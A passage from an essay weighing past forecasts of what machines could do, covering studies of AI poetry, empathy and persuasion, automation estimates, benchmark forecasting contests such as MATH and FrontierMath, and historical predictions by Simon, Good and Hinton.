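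Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested whether 1,634 people could tell ChatGPT's poems from those of well-known poets. Each person read five poems by a poet such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot and five that ChatGPT had written in the same poet's style. The researchers used the first five poems ChatGPT produced rather than picking the best. Readers correctly identified the author as human or machine 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm and generally preferred ChatGPT's.

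Few of these readers were used to reading poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The result is therefore little evidence of what a good critic would prefer.

A test with pictures gave a similar result. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed about 11,000 of his readers 50 pictures, some by human artists and some by AI. The median reader classified 60 per cent correctly, and the two pictures most often named as favourites were both by AI. But Alexander had chosen good AI pictures and left out those with obvious faults, so the result depended partly on his judgement.

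Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used more demanding judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with postgraduate training and AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared them without knowing which was which. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both their likeness to the author's style and their quality.

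This experiment bears most directly on the 2013 argument. Probably none of the experts could have written their demanding standards as a program, yet a model could meet those standards after enough examples. However, the passages were short and imitated existing authors.

Frey and Osborne centred their argument on that limitation when they returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), they wrote that AI does best where people know what they want to optimise, such as the score in a video game, but asked, "if the goal is to generate something entirely new, for what do you optimize?" Frey told the magazine that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs", since a program can write in the style of Shakespeare only because Shakespeare already existed.

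In 2013 Frey and Osborne said that novelty was easy to generate and value was the hard part. Ten years later machines could produce things that people valued, and novelty had become the hard part. Perhaps they always meant novelty that people come to value. That claim is more defensible but still hard to test, because people may take decades to recognise a breakthrough. It also applies to far fewer workers, since most graphic designers and copywriters earn their living from competent variations on what already exists. The 2013 forecast had given graphic designers an 8.2 per cent probability of automation.

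### Empathy and persuasion in writing

Machines have also improved at text conversation, which Frey and Osborne had used as an example of a social task too hard for machines. In 2025 Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when it had been instructed to adopt a particular character.

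An early study of machine empathy, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers and colleagues, 2023), gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79 per cent of their evaluations and rated 45 per cent of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'.

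The doctors were volunteers on a public forum, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the program's. A busy doctor who writes "That needs an X-ray" may be kind in person. The raters were also not the patients who had asked the questions. The study shows that a program can write a sympathetic reply and that doctors who volunteer to answer strangers often don't.

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger, because the human persuaders had good reason to try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner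 was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. For another group, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

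| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They also saw how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been chance. No one in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI's average.

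Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

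Frey and Osborne's prediction was about whether machines would persuade, so the AI counts against it even if it persuades by piling up facts. One could object that this is not the social intelligence they had in mind, since they thought persuasion would require a machine to recognise and respond to emotions as they arise. But Deep Blue did not have to think like Kasparov to beat him. Even without its advantage in speed, the AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world.

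The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants chatted with an AI or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI more empathetic than the canvassers.

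Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid to read a stranger's messages for several minutes, which few voters or donors would do. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage without their voices and faces.

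O\*NET defines persuasion as getting others "to change their minds or behavior", and these experiments tested both. Thirteen years is within the decade or two that Frey and Osborne had in mind. Their claim that machines would not soon persuade people was therefore wrong for written conversations between strangers, though nobody has shown that it was wrong for in-person conversations.

Frey and Osborne moved towards this narrower position. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they argue in their reappraisal that machines are more likely to take over jobs that people can do remotely and that AI will make in-person communication skills more valuable. They still consider creative jobs less prone to automation, but expect creative workers to face more competition and lower wages as content becomes easier to make.

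### Whether people want a human maker

None of these experiments measures artistic achievement. A rating given after one reading shows that somebody liked a poem, but it doesn't show whether anyone will want to reread it in fifty years. A sympathetic answer to one medical question is very different from the care of a doctor who has known the patient since childhood and will see her again next month.

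People also care who made a thing. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers rated poems lower when they believed a machine had written them. Rubin and colleagues found the same with empathy in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had sent them. The wording could not explain the difference, so part of what people wanted was for another person to care.

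A machine could perhaps write a better wedding speech than the bride's brother, but the guests would still want to hear his. Better machines won't change that preference, so it is a more durable reason for some work to stay with people than any argument about ability. Chess is an encouraging precedent, since people still watch human champions play although a phone could beat them.

But this is a claim about what people will pay for, whereas Frey and Osborne had asked what equipment could do. It also applies only when buyers care about the work's origin, and a shop that needs a product description usually doesn't. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform got about 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned about 5 per cent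 less. The best freelancers were no better protected than the others. These losses were small and covered only a few months, but they are consistent with the lower wages that Frey and Osborne came to expect.

### The 2013 ranking and language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock asked people to judge which tasks in each occupation a language model could help with. A task counted as fully exposed if the model could at least halve the time needed to do it without loss of quality, and as half exposed if this would also require additional software. The table shows the five occupations with the highest exposure by this measure, followed by three in which the raters found no exposed tasks.

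| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Exposure to language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |
| Tyre repairers and changers | 70% | 0% |
| Roofers' helpers | 72% | 0% |
| Bus and truck mechanics | 73% | 0% |

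The two columns measure different things. The 2013 figure was the probability that machines could do every task in an occupation. Exposure in 2023 means that a tool could save time, and a writer who works twice as fast may keep her job. Manual jobs also have low exposure partly because the 2023 measure considered language models and not robots. But robots still handle objects badly in unfamiliar places, so roofers' helpers have not turned out to be easier to automate than writers. The prediction that creative and social work would be automated last was wrong, at least for work done in writing.

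The forecast that whole creative occupations would survive has held up so far. Writers, designers and public relations specialists still have jobs, and no machine does all their tasks. What Frey and Osborne wrote about creativity also remains strictly correct, because engineers found a way to train machines on human preferences, which falls under the exception they stated. But they attached no such condition to their 3.8 per cent probability that machines will be able to do writers' work, and that figure now looks far too low.

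The top of the 2013 ranking has lasted better. Recreational therapists came first, at 0.28 per cent, followed by supervisors of mechanics and directors of emergency management. Oral surgeons were ninth and supervisors of firefighters tenth. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, listed oral surgeons and supervisors of firefighters among the occupations for which it was least useful. The 2013 model rated both as safe largely because they scored highly for social skills, but a chatbot is of little use to them mainly because somebody has to be in the operating theatre or at the fire.

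## Forecasts with numbers: mathematics and reasoning tests since 2016

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a probability of automation in 2013, but their figures are hard to check because they set no firm date and required a machine to do every task in the job. Researchers have since collected forecasts about much narrower tasks, many of them tests that a computer can mark. The forecasters recorded the task, the date and the probability beforehand, so nobody has to decide years later whether "foreseeable" meant five years or twenty, or which kind of translator a forecaster meant. The record includes successful forecasts as well as failures, whereas people tend to remember a quotation because it turned out wrong.

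### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 5 per cent chance has not said that it won't happen, so a single such event proves little against him. The usual way to compare forecasters is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If he gave 5 per cent to an event that happened, his score is

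(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

Lower scores are better, and 1 is the worst possible. If the event had not happened, he would have scored 0.0025. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score tells us more over many forecasts. Suppose he gives 5 per cent to each of 20 events. If one of them happens, as he should expect, his average is (0.9025 + 19 × 0.0025) ÷ 20 = 0.0475. If four happen, his average is 0.1825, and he would have done better to say 20 per cent each time, which gives 0.16. He cannot improve his prospects by exaggerating. If he believes the chance is q and states p, he expects a score of

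q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used Brier scores to compare language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

### What researchers expected in 2016

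In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about 32 tasks. The 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading conferences in the field, and each task was considered by at least 24 of them. The table shows, for each task, the year by which their combined answers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of success.

| Task and standard | Even chance by | Result |
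|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Later than forecast. Programs still lost to good players after that date. |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About right. A program beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in the tournament itself. |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | Later than forecast. A robot folded unfamiliar laundry for two hours in 2025, but nobody showed that it was as fast as shop staff. |
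| Write a simple sorting program from a description and examples | 2024 | Earlier, by about 2021. |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Earlier, by about 2023. |
| Beat the fastest runners over five kilometres of city streets | 2028 | Probably earlier, in 2026. |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Earlier, in 2025. |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Partly done by 2026. |

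Machines should manage about half of all tasks before their even-chance dates, so an early success does not by itself make a forecast wrong. The researchers were more wrong about the order of the tasks than about most of the dates. They expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before a machine could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. Even if the company's marking was generous, the task took about nine years instead of the predicted 34.

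The error does not depend simply on whether a task is mental or physical. The Honor robot ran a half marathon in about 50 minutes, averaging about 12 minutes per five kilometres, which is faster than any person has run five kilometres. However, it ran on a prepared course, so it arguably did not quite meet the standard.

Several other dates have passed without anyone running the test as Grace and colleagues worded it. One task was to handle telephone banking as well as a human operator "without annoying customers more than humans". Machines do a lot of telephone banking, but finding out whether they meet that condition would take a careful study.

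The combined dates also hide large disagreements. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up in which nine researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of human-level translation to reach 50 per cent. Their answers ranged from one year to 200, with a median of ten. Three researchers answered the same question about laundry, and their median was another five years, which has also passed. The form of the question also affected the answers. In 2016 some people gave a year for a stated probability and others gave a probability for a stated year. For machines doing every task, the first form produced waiting times about 30 per cent shorter.

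Respondents' forecasts changed little after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year.

### The MATH test

Jacob Steinhardt's research group created MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests for school students. In August 2021, when the best program solved 6.9 per cent of the problems, Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest about MATH and three other tests. Professional forecasters entered through the company Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. They predicted the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years.

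*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the first year's results. The forecasters had expected a top score of 12.7 per cent on MATH, and the best program got 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, they had expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68 per cent. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. They had not expected MATH to pass 50 per cent until 2025, and even that forecast had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly bold.

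The forecasters were too optimistic about one of the other tests, which measured how well programs recognise pictures altered slightly to fool them. A program that is easy to fool is less useful than its ordinary test scores suggest. The forecasters expected 70.4 per cent, but programs improved somewhat more slowly.

Luck made the MATH error look bigger, because the 50.3 per cent result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better for 2022. Their forecast for 2025 would have looked no better, since the score they expected that year had arrived three years early.

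Hypermind's website sometimes limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but this does not seem to fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety thought there was about a 25 per cent chance of a score above 50.3 per cent in 2026, so it must have thought this far less likely for 2022. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own prediction, wrote that even with better tools, the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile.

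Most specialists would probably have made no better forecasts. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do.

The reasons such a score can jump are easier to see in hindsight. If a problem takes five steps and a program gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it solves 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 per cent of such problems. At 87 per cent per step, it solves 0.87⁵ ≈ 50 per cent. Researchers also found that language models did much better if they wrote out their working, and better still if they tried a problem many times and gave the most common answer. Hardly anyone had tried these methods on MATH by August 2021. A commenter on Steinhardt's article argued that with so few methods tried, forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of scores, though he admitted he had not said so beforehand.

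Forecasters then expected too much. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3 per cent for 2023, but the result was 69.6 per cent, just below the range in which the crowd had put half its probability. The error was about 7 points, compared with 38 the year before.

### A gold medal at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems with full proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a system that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

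The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the result a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Treating each group as one forecaster, their Brier scores on the question are about 0.95 and 0.84.

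Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models raise all four scores together, so the table is evidence of one large mistake about language models more than of four separate ones.

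The Olympiad result was also partly due to that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. A normal contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which was extremely hard. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as the rest. If there had been two ordinary hard problems, the systems might have missed gold, and the forecasters' error might have been a year or so smaller.

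Participants did much better than members of the public across the 38 questions decided by mid-2025, so they were not generally bad at forecasting. Nor were they pessimistic about technology in general, because their forecasts for green technology were too hopeful. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

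Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but predicting no change would have been useless for MATH.

### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the best models scored over 90 per cent on MATH, which left little room to measure further improvement. That November the research organisation Epoch AI launched a far harder test, which Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath*. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of new, unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. One sample problem asks for a degree-19 polynomial with a particular structure.

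The answer to each problem is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check. The problems are meant to leave less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly. A model may write and run computer programs while it works, and it gets a point for a correct answer even if it could not prove that answer. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2 per cent of the problems.

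Several leading mathematicians looked at the harder problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them would take a real expert in the field or a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related area, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. According to Wolf (2025), he also predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and thought them harder than Olympiad problems, but this was not a forecast.

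Epoch AI also interviewed mathematicians about how soon machines would do research. Tao did not expect AI to do it unassisted within three or four years. He said the models of the time learned little from a failed attempt, and that some areas had only about a dozen relevant papers to learn from. Richard Borcherds guessed machines would overtake people at research in about ten years. He gave little weight to claims that AI would never do certain mathematics for lack of understanding, because he had heard strong chess players say the same about chess.

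In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that could take experts weeks, and kept 48 of them private for testing. The best model solved three of those 48, or 6.3 per cent.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original set |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original set |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original set |
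| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Corrected set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98 per cent. The more exact figure of 97.6 per cent comes from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, which also reported that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated, meaning so easy for the best models that it can't distinguish between them. The corrected set has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6 per cent is 40 of the other 41.

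The scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. At the launch in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after human checks, the final count was 42 per cent of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

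A model that solves a faulty problem correctly usually gets no point, so the errors lowered the old scores. Digital Applied (2026) notes that all the models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed much the same. If no model could score on any of the 19 faulty problems, a perfect one would have got only 31 out of 50, or 62 per cent, on the original set, and GPT-6 Astra would have got about 60 per cent. Alternatively, o4-mini's three correct answers come to about 10 per cent if only the 30 or so sound problems are counted. By either comparison, the best score rose roughly tenfold in 14 months.

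Epoch AI also changed the test conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as much text to work with per problem because they kept running into the limit, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The use of AI in the review could also have favoured the models slightly, because the review would have been less likely to flag a wrong answer that a model and the problem's author had both reached.

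Even so, the forecast that the problems would remain too hard for AI for several years was wrong. Tao had seen problems from the first three tiers, before Tier 4 existed, and by June 2026, 19 months after the launch, the best models were solving about 87 per cent of the problems in those tiers.

### Whether the answers had leaked

A high score means little if the answers were in the model's training data. This is a serious worry for MATH, because anyone can download its problems and solutions. Prior exposure to the answers cannot explain the Olympiad result, because the organisers write new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest.

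FrontierMath is unpublished, but OpenAI paid for its development and has seen many of the problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If this access explained the scores of OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28 than on the other 20.

GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not do better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two attempts, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of the rest. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, by 52 per cent to 42. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a small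 advantage remains possible. GPT-6 Astra's score makes a large advantage on Tier 4 unlikely, because it missed only one private problem and so must have solved all, or all but one, of those OpenAI had not seen.

Models can also find shortcuts in the published literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. This was not cheating, because Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, as a mathematician would. But the problem's author had not known about the preprint, so the problem was easier than the author believed.

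### Tests and jobs

FrontierMath tests whether a machine can find numbers that somebody already knows. It leaves out most of the rest of a mathematician's job, which includes choosing a question worth asking, noticing when it is hopeless, and writing a proof that others can follow. Epoch AI acknowledged from the start that solving FrontierMath problems was not the same as constructing original proofs. Grace and colleagues had asked a question about mathematical research that covered more of the job, since it required machines to think of the theorems as well as prove them.

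Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. One example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This was less than two years after Tao had doubted that AI would do unassisted research within three or four years. But a few results do not make such research routine, and Tao may have meant a machine that can carry on a research programme by itself.

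Researchers have also tested models on unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that are still unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of these for their interest and difficulty and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to settle each problem with a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

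The gap between 97.6 per cent and 3 per cent shows that a score on one test may be a poor guide to performance on harder work. Mathematicians have failed to solve these harder problems, and few people would settle two of them for $300 each, so the gap does not show that machines are worse than mathematicians.

When models succeed at research problems, it is often through persistence. Scientific American describes a trial in which they were especially good at finding obscure papers and trying familiar techniques one after another. In one case, a model produced a valid proof using a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

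Forecasts about real work are harder to settle than forecasts about tests, even when they are written down with a date. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, with AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, its writer had decided that the prediction was wrong, but a closer look showed that this was less clear, as the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* explains.

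Models can also do well on tests before they are useful in practice. In early 2025, when models already scored well on programming tests, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. It chose at random which of their 246 tasks they could use AI for. Machine learning experts had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 38 per cent, economists by 39 per cent and the programmers by 24 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but after the trial they still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result may well not hold for those of 2026.

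## How often such predictions fail

Bar-Hillel's "never" and Hofstadter's "No" are well known partly because they were wrong. People like to repeat a claim that machines can't do something once a machine has done it, but they rarely repeat one that turned out right. Estimating how often such claims fail therefore requires a record of the ones that held as well as the ones that were refuted. Comparing sceptics with optimists also requires the optimists' record.

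### How one list of failures fits two records

Suppose somebody recorded every dated prediction about what machines would do in two imaginary fields, A and B, and checked each one when its date arrived. The numbers are invented.

| | Done by the date | Not done by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster said machines could not do it by then | 20 in A, 20 in B | 5 in A, 380 in B |
| Forecaster said machines would do it by then | 60 in A, 60 in B | 15 in A, 140 in B |

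Suppose sceptics made 20 failed predictions in each of two fields. In field A, they made 25 predictions in total, so they were wrong 80 per cent of the time, while optimists were wrong 20 per cent of the time. In field B, the sceptics made 400 predictions, so they were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, while optimists were wrong 70 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only about the sceptics' failures might trust the optimists in both fields, which would be a bad mistake in B.

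Predictions without a date distort the record further, because they can only be settled against the sceptic. The claim that machines will never do a task is proved wrong if a machine does it, and the claim that they will do it some day is proved right. As long as no machine has done the task, both claims remain open.

The record also lacks predictions from researchers who never published one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early forecasts to their original sources. He notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no opinion on how fast the field would progress towards human-level machines. He suggests that most of the scientists may have been more doubtful than the famous optimists but had less reason to write about it.

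### Simon's forecasts and others like them

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote another of his ten-year forecasts, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

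A computer chess champion arrived thirty years after the deadline, and most psychologists never turned their theories into programs. The forecast about music is harder to judge because it depends on which critics one asks.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once to Simon and Newell's forecasts in his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). His rule for anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in his own time was "Never make negative predictions." He was presumably being sarcastic, since according to Simon and Newell's reply he thought their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. But forecasters do have an incentive to follow the rule, and if they do, many sceptical predictions that would have come true never get into print.

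Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote this from his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The prediction was wrong whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser thinks the context makes Simon's claim less extreme, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. But people could keep those jobs even if machines could do everything, so the context does little to soften his claim about what machines would be able to do. Suppose a machine can do an hour's bookkeeping in one minute and an hour's gardening in fifty minutes. It is faster than a person at both, but a firm with few machines will use them for the books and hire people for the garden. Simon's forecast about jobs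 was much more accurate than his claim about machines' abilities. He expected people to keep work that involved handling things in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face, and in 1985 they still did nearly all of it.

The British mathematician I.J. Good made similar forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he was expecting a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

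Some famous promises are not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky did make some bold forecasts, including one in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

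### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* quotes him comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote at the edge of a cliff. He thought it was completely obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

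Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that they earned an average of $571,000 in the United States in 2025 and that demand for them was growing. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that their number is rising steadily and should grow by at least 26 per cent over the next three decades. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiologists' society, told Xataka that Spain has more radiologists than before but that demand has grown faster. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read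 the scans.

Hinton was right that AI would become important in radiology. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation means that companies may sell a device, and doesn't measure how much hospitals use it. But *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes programs that help radiologists find abnormalities, measure tumours and decide which scans are urgent, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation.

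Whether these programs are better than radiologists depends on the scan and the radiologist. El Espectador credits Hinton with foreseeing machines that match or exceed doctors at reading certain images. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that on emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints, AI is about as good as a typical radiologist but worse than a specialist in that kind of image. It may flag a nipple as a possible tumour, which can lead to further tests, so he thinks it currently creates more work than it saves. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out that a program can be more reliable on average and still make mistakes that no person would make. Somebody then has to find those mistakes among the correct answers.

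Ángel Morales, another Spanish radiologist, blames Hinton's error on the assumption that radiology consists only of recognising patterns. Radiologists also weigh a patient's symptoms and history, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the decision. He adds that European law requires a radiologist to supervise these systems. Radiologists have an interest in saying that machines cannot replace them, but the figures for pay and employment support their claim.

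Hinton's forecast about reading images had not come true by 2021 but had partly come true by 2026. His advice was worse, because it assumed that a machine that could do the job's main task would eliminate the job. If medical schools had followed it, today's shortage of radiologists would be more severe.

### Sceptical predictions that held

David Levy won his ten-year bet that no computer would beat him at chess. His bet is an unusually good example of a prediction that held, because the people who bet against him thought a computer would beat him. ALPAC's doubts about useful machine translation also held for the near future. Two more predictions came from supporters of computer research.

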